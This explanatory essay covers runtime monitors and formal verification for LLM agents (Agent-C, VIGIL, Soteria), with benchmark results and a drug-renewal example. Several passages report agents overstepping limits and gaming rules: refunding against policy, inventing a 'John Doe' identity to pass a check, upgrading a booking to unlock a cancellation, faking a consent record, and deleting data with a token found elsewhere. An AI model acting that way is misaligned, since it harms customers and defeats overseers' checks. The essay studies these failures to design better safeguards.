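Postcondition: the pharmacy's confirmation shows the same drug, dose and days.

The symbol ∈ means "is one of", *L* is the approved list, and the arrow means "if … then". This contract covers rules 1 to 4. Rule 5 depends on what happened earlier in the run, so it needs temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. The formulas below apply to patients on a blood thinner and use the notation of Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*:

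| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | □(renew(*x*) → ◇⁻ clear(*x*)) | Before any renewal for patient *x*, she has said that she has had no bleeding |
| No bleeding | □(renew(*x*) → ¬◇⁻ bleed(*x*)) | The agent never renews for a patient who has already reported bleeding in this run |
| Refer | □(bleed(*x*) → ◇⁺ refer(*x*)) | If a patient reports bleeding, the agent refers her at some later step |

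The box □ means "at every step of the run", ◇⁻ means "at some earlier step", ◇⁺ means "at some later step", and ¬ means "not". The letter *x* stands for the same patient throughout a formula, so one patient's answer cannot justify another's renewal.

Here a run ends when the agent closes the request, and a referral that hasn't happened by then violates the "Refer" rule. In the usual form of temporal logic, runs never end, so an agent could put off a referral for ever without breaking the rule.

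### Two runs checked by hand

Ruth takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The agent could handle her request in either of these ways:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Ruth's history | Reads Ruth's history |
| 2 | Asks about bleeding; she has had none | Renews warfarin for 90 days |
| 3 | Renews warfarin for 90 days | Asks about bleeding; she has had nosebleeds |
| 4 | Closes the request | Closes the request |

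In run A, the only renewal is at step 3. Ruth said at step 2 that she had had no bleeding, so the run satisfies "Ask first". She never reported bleeding, so the run also satisfies "No bleeding", and "Refer" requires nothing.

In run B, the agent renews the drug at step 2, having only read the history, which breaks "Ask first". Ruth reports bleeding at step 3 and the agent never refers her, which breaks "Refer". But the run satisfies "No bleeding", the literal version of rule 5, because Ruth had not reported any bleeding when the agent renewed the drug.

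A program can also act on the two violations at different times. It can block the renewal at step 2, because nothing that happens later could make the renewal comply. For the missing referral, the program has to wait until the agent tries to close the request, when it could keep the request open and alert a clinician.

### Agent-C, VIGIL and Soteria

Three recent research systems enforce rules of this kind on agents: Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*), VIGIL (Li and colleagues), and the system described in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026).

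| | Agent-C | VIGIL | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rules can cover | The order of calls, their values and results, and facts in the company's database | The order of calls, their values and results, and whether two calls used the same value | Tool contracts, the order of calls, and where a value came from |
| When it checks | While the model is producing a call | Just before each call runs | The whole plan before the first call, then each call before it runs |
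| What it guarantees | Any call it allows leaves the run able to comply | The verdict is correct for the recorded run | No call that would break a rule goes ahead |
| Main assumption | The database facts are correct | The record of calls is complete | The tools behave as their contracts state |

All three guarantees also assume that the rules are the right ones.

Agent-C's access to the database matters when the list of calls doesn't contain the facts needed to check a rule. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C looked up how the customer had paid and blocked the refund.

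When Agent-C rejects a call, it makes the model produce another. With open models it can discard only the faulty part, such as one argument, while with commercial models it has to ask again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run can still end without breaking a rule, this remains true after any call Agent-C allows. The proof does not guarantee that every task finishes properly, because Agent-C ends the run with an error if the model stops with a duty outstanding.

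Soteria has the agent write a plan as a diagram of steps and conditions before it calls any tool. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the contracts and rules. In He and colleagues' example, an airline's agent must confirm that a passenger has not yet flown before cancelling a reservation. A plan that looks up the reservation, checks its age and cancels it fails the proof because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. The agent gets up to eight attempts to repair a plan. Because the agent may depart from the plan while working, a monitor checks each tool call again.

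### Safety, completed tasks and cost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customers of a shop and an airline and supplies a written policy for each business. Tests by He and colleagues used a newer version, τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a collection of longer jobs such as editing files. The table compares agents given the policy only in their instructions with the same agents under enforcement.

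| System and model | Tasks | Runs with no violation, unguarded | Completed within the rules, unguarded | Completed within the rules, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 87.7% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
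| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 82.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With enforcement, every run in these tests was free of violations. But each team measured violations against the rules its own system enforced, so a monitor that works correctly would score 100 per cent even if the rules were wrong. He and colleagues corrected some badly written rules and added missing ones while checking their results.

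The completion figures are more informative, since a monitor could avoid every violation by blocking everything. Completion rose in all six rows, and Soteria nearly doubled Opus's rate in the shop. Many of the unguarded model's failures there were tasks it abandoned. In one case it made 11 calls to gather what it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. With Soteria, the model had a plan that specified its next action.

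Most of the safety gain came from the monitor rather than the proofs. He et al. added Soteria's parts one at a time with a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, on the airline tasks. With an unproved plan, 74 per cent of runs had no violation. Proving the plans raised this to 80 per cent, and adding the monitor raised it to 100 per cent. Completion within the rules rose from 44 to 60 per cent over the same stages.

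That 60 per cent came from a single attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times, allowing three repairs per plan instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent. Its best rival, AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that does no planning, averaged 48.0 per cent. The margins of error overlapped, so it is uncertain whether Soteria outperforms AgentSpec with that model, though it clearly outperforms an unguarded agent.

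Enforcement can also add time and cost. Agent-C took 44 per cent longer than an unguarded agent in tests with the open model Qwen3-32B. With Opus, Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, mainly because the agent made a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43. An extra 48 cents would be 12 per cent of Doctronic's $4 fee for a renewal.

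Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs of agents using "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools from outside suppliers. It caught 95.8 per cent of the runs with violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. VIGIL's logic is exact, but it can still make errors because a program has to convert messy commands into standard events and a language model has to draft the rules. In 216 further runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL found 34 confirmed violations. One revealed a flaw in the specification of NVIDIA's skills, which the company acknowledged.

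### When blocking unsafe actions achieves little

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open models on τ-bench and had each model check its own proposed actions against the policy before they took effect. The checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of the forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely.

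Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, treat this as one of the field's most important findings. They summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely. The study's own results do not support that summary:

| Model | Tasks | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, checker with the policy |
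|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one did not lower it in any row. Agents with a checker also needed more computation, processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The study does show that these models rarely found a permitted way to finish a task after the checker had blocked a forbidden one. In nearly 85 per cent of interventions, they repeated themselves or stalled.

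Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, even with small models. Qwen3-8B completed 11 per cent of the shop tasks within the rules by itself and 42 per cent with Agent-C. Agent-C probably did better partly because it checks exact rules against the database, while Sah and colleagues relied on a language model's reading of the policy. The studies also used different models and different definitions of a violation, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor matters. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", to both the 94 per cent finding and the claim that enforcement can achieve 100 per cent compliance.

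### Rules that lose their meaning in translation

A hospital pharmacist is unlikely to write □(renew(*x*) → ◇⁻ clear(*x*)), so developers often ask a language model to translate a policy from English. The result may be a valid formula with the wrong meaning. "Ask about bleeding before renewing" might become

□(ask(*x*) → ◇⁺ renew(*x*)),

which requires the agent to renew the drug for everyone it asks, including people who are bleeding.

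Dantas and colleagues report how often this happened on a benchmark called Planetarium, where models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o produced valid text 96.1 per cent of the time but kept the meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model kept the meaning 34.2 per cent of the time. These figures also have a "Very Low" rating, which means further studies would probably find substantially different ones. They come from one benchmark about planning problems rather than safety rules, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

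Kamath and colleagues had better results when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the shop's policy. An agent working under the translated rules completed 42.1 per cent of tasks with no violation, the same as under the handwritten rules. The translated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include unnecessary checks. The test also covered only one policy, which was already fairly precise, and agreement on 115 tasks doesn't show that the two sets of rules agree in every case.

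People make mistakes in logic too. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to read the patient's history, then ask about bleeding, then renew. She might write two rules, "ask before renewing" and "read the history before asking". Kamath and colleagues warn that chaining rules like this adds a requirement. The agent could not ask about bleeding without first reading the history, even if a patient called only to report a nosebleed.

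To limit such errors, VIGIL allows its language model to use only terms that appear in the recorded run, and the system reports any clause it cannot express instead of silently keeping it. He and colleagues checked each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules. FRET's fixed sentence patterns would reduce the risk further by leaving less for a model to interpret. The renewal company could also run each new rule on its old transcripts and ask clinicians about every case where the rule conflicts with the original approval.

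### A record of consent is not consent

A machine can check even a perfectly translated rule only against records of what happened. τ-bench requires an agent to get the customer's approval before certain changes. To check this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called "action_confirmed", which only records that the customer approved. A rule can require this record before any change, but an agent that called the tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the rule.

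A program can check that a record exists, but not that the record is true. This is the grounding problem. Sah and colleagues describe a customer who was reluctant to give details that would prove his identity. The agent invented the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted them. The run would have satisfied a rule that required a successful identity check.

Designers can narrow the gap by controlling who writes the record. If Ruth has to press a button in her own app, and only the app can create a consent record, the agent cannot invent one. Designers can also require a value to come from a trusted source. One of Soteria's airline rules allows a refund only if the amount derives from an earlier lookup of the reservation. Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any customer or order number that did not appear in earlier tool results. None of these checks shows that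 Ruth pressed the button herself or understood what she was agreeing to.

The same distinction applies to the agent's other duties:

| Duty | What a program can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Renew only approved drugs | The drug in every renewal | Whether the list is right |
| Ask about bleeding | That the agent sent the question and received an answer | Whether the patient understood it |
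| Refer complex cases | That certain listed conditions led to a referral | Complex cases that nobody listed |
| Be honest | That doses and dates in a message match the records | True statements that give a false impression |

The honesty check works only if messages to patients pass through the checker. VIGIL cannot check anything that never appears as a tool call, including calculations inside a script it cannot read.

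Agents can also comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. In one airline run without enforcement, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the policy let business passengers cancel. The benchmark gave the run full marks, but He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have stopped this run because the agent never checked whether the passenger had flown. If the agent had made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, Soteria's two cancellation rules would have allowed the cancellation. Somebody would have to foresee this workaround and write a rule against it, such as one that uses the class the customer originally booked.

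### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable, which is far more ambitious than checking its tool calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

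In Soteria's small-scale version, tool contracts serve as the world model, policy rules as the specification, and Dafny as the verifier. This works because Soteria's world consists of reservations, refunds and files, which software controls. Proving that "no renewal will cause a dangerous fall" would require modelling how each patient's blood pressure responds to the tablets, other drugs and hot weather.

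Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model behind it. He adds that for most of the serious dangers from AI, nobody can build a sufficiently accurate model or collect the detailed data on starting conditions that it would need.

Supporters can reply that a model does not have to be accurate if its errors overstate the risk. Engineers have used this approach successfully in aviation, where the proofs about ACAS X depend on stated assumptions about how aircraft can move. It is harder to apply to medicine, because a model that covered every patient's possible reactions might never rule out a fall, and the agent would then have to refer everyone.

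Researchers have made more progress on the verifier than on the world model. Dantas and colleagues report that their tool, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs for 86 per cent of a standard set of programs, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the guaranteed-safe approach, with £59 million. But Agent-C, VIGIL and Soteria all prove or check facts about software actions, and better provers will not predict how a patient will react to a drug. Dickson's objection still applies to the renewal agent's medical outcomes, though it has little force against a proof that the agent cannot renew an unlisted drug.

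### What a certifier could accept from a monitor

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, suggests that regulators may have to rely on monitors because nobody can fully verify the inside of a language model. He argues that monitors could link each written requirement to the program that enforces it, provide evidence from the system in operation, and show why an action was blocked. In his view, certification standards would have to change to accept run-time evidence alongside traditional verification. This is a proposal, and he doesn't test whether a regulator would agree, but aviation already has a standard for monitors that hand control to a trusted fallback.

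A certifier of the renewal agent would first need evidence that every renewal passes through the monitor. A monitor that watched only the company's approved tools might have missed the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent used a token it had found elsewhere. The pharmacy should therefore accept renewals only from the monitor, which would hold the only credentials for sending them.

The certifier would also have to trust the monitor's code. Agent-C and VIGIL use Z3, a large general-purpose program for solving logical formulas, which could be difficult to qualify under aviation's rules for tools. Soteria uses such a solver only to prove plans. Its run-time monitor is a much simpler program to verify, because it goes through the list of past calls and compares their order and values directly.

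Evidence about the monitor can stay valid after a change of language model, unlike a clean record. A proof that the monitor blocks unlisted drugs holds as long as the monitor, the tools and the list stay the same. The company would still need new evidence that the agent refers complex cases and completes enough legitimate renewals.

The monitor's log of blocked calls is useful evidence too. Suppose it blocks 20 calls per 10,000 requests before an update and 100 afterwards. No forbidden renewal reaches a pharmacy in either period, so a count of violations would show no change. But the fivefold rise in attempts would be a sign that the new model follows its instructions less reliably, which matters most for duties that the monitor cannot check. A certifier could require the company to return to full physician review whenever blocked calls exceeded a stated limit.
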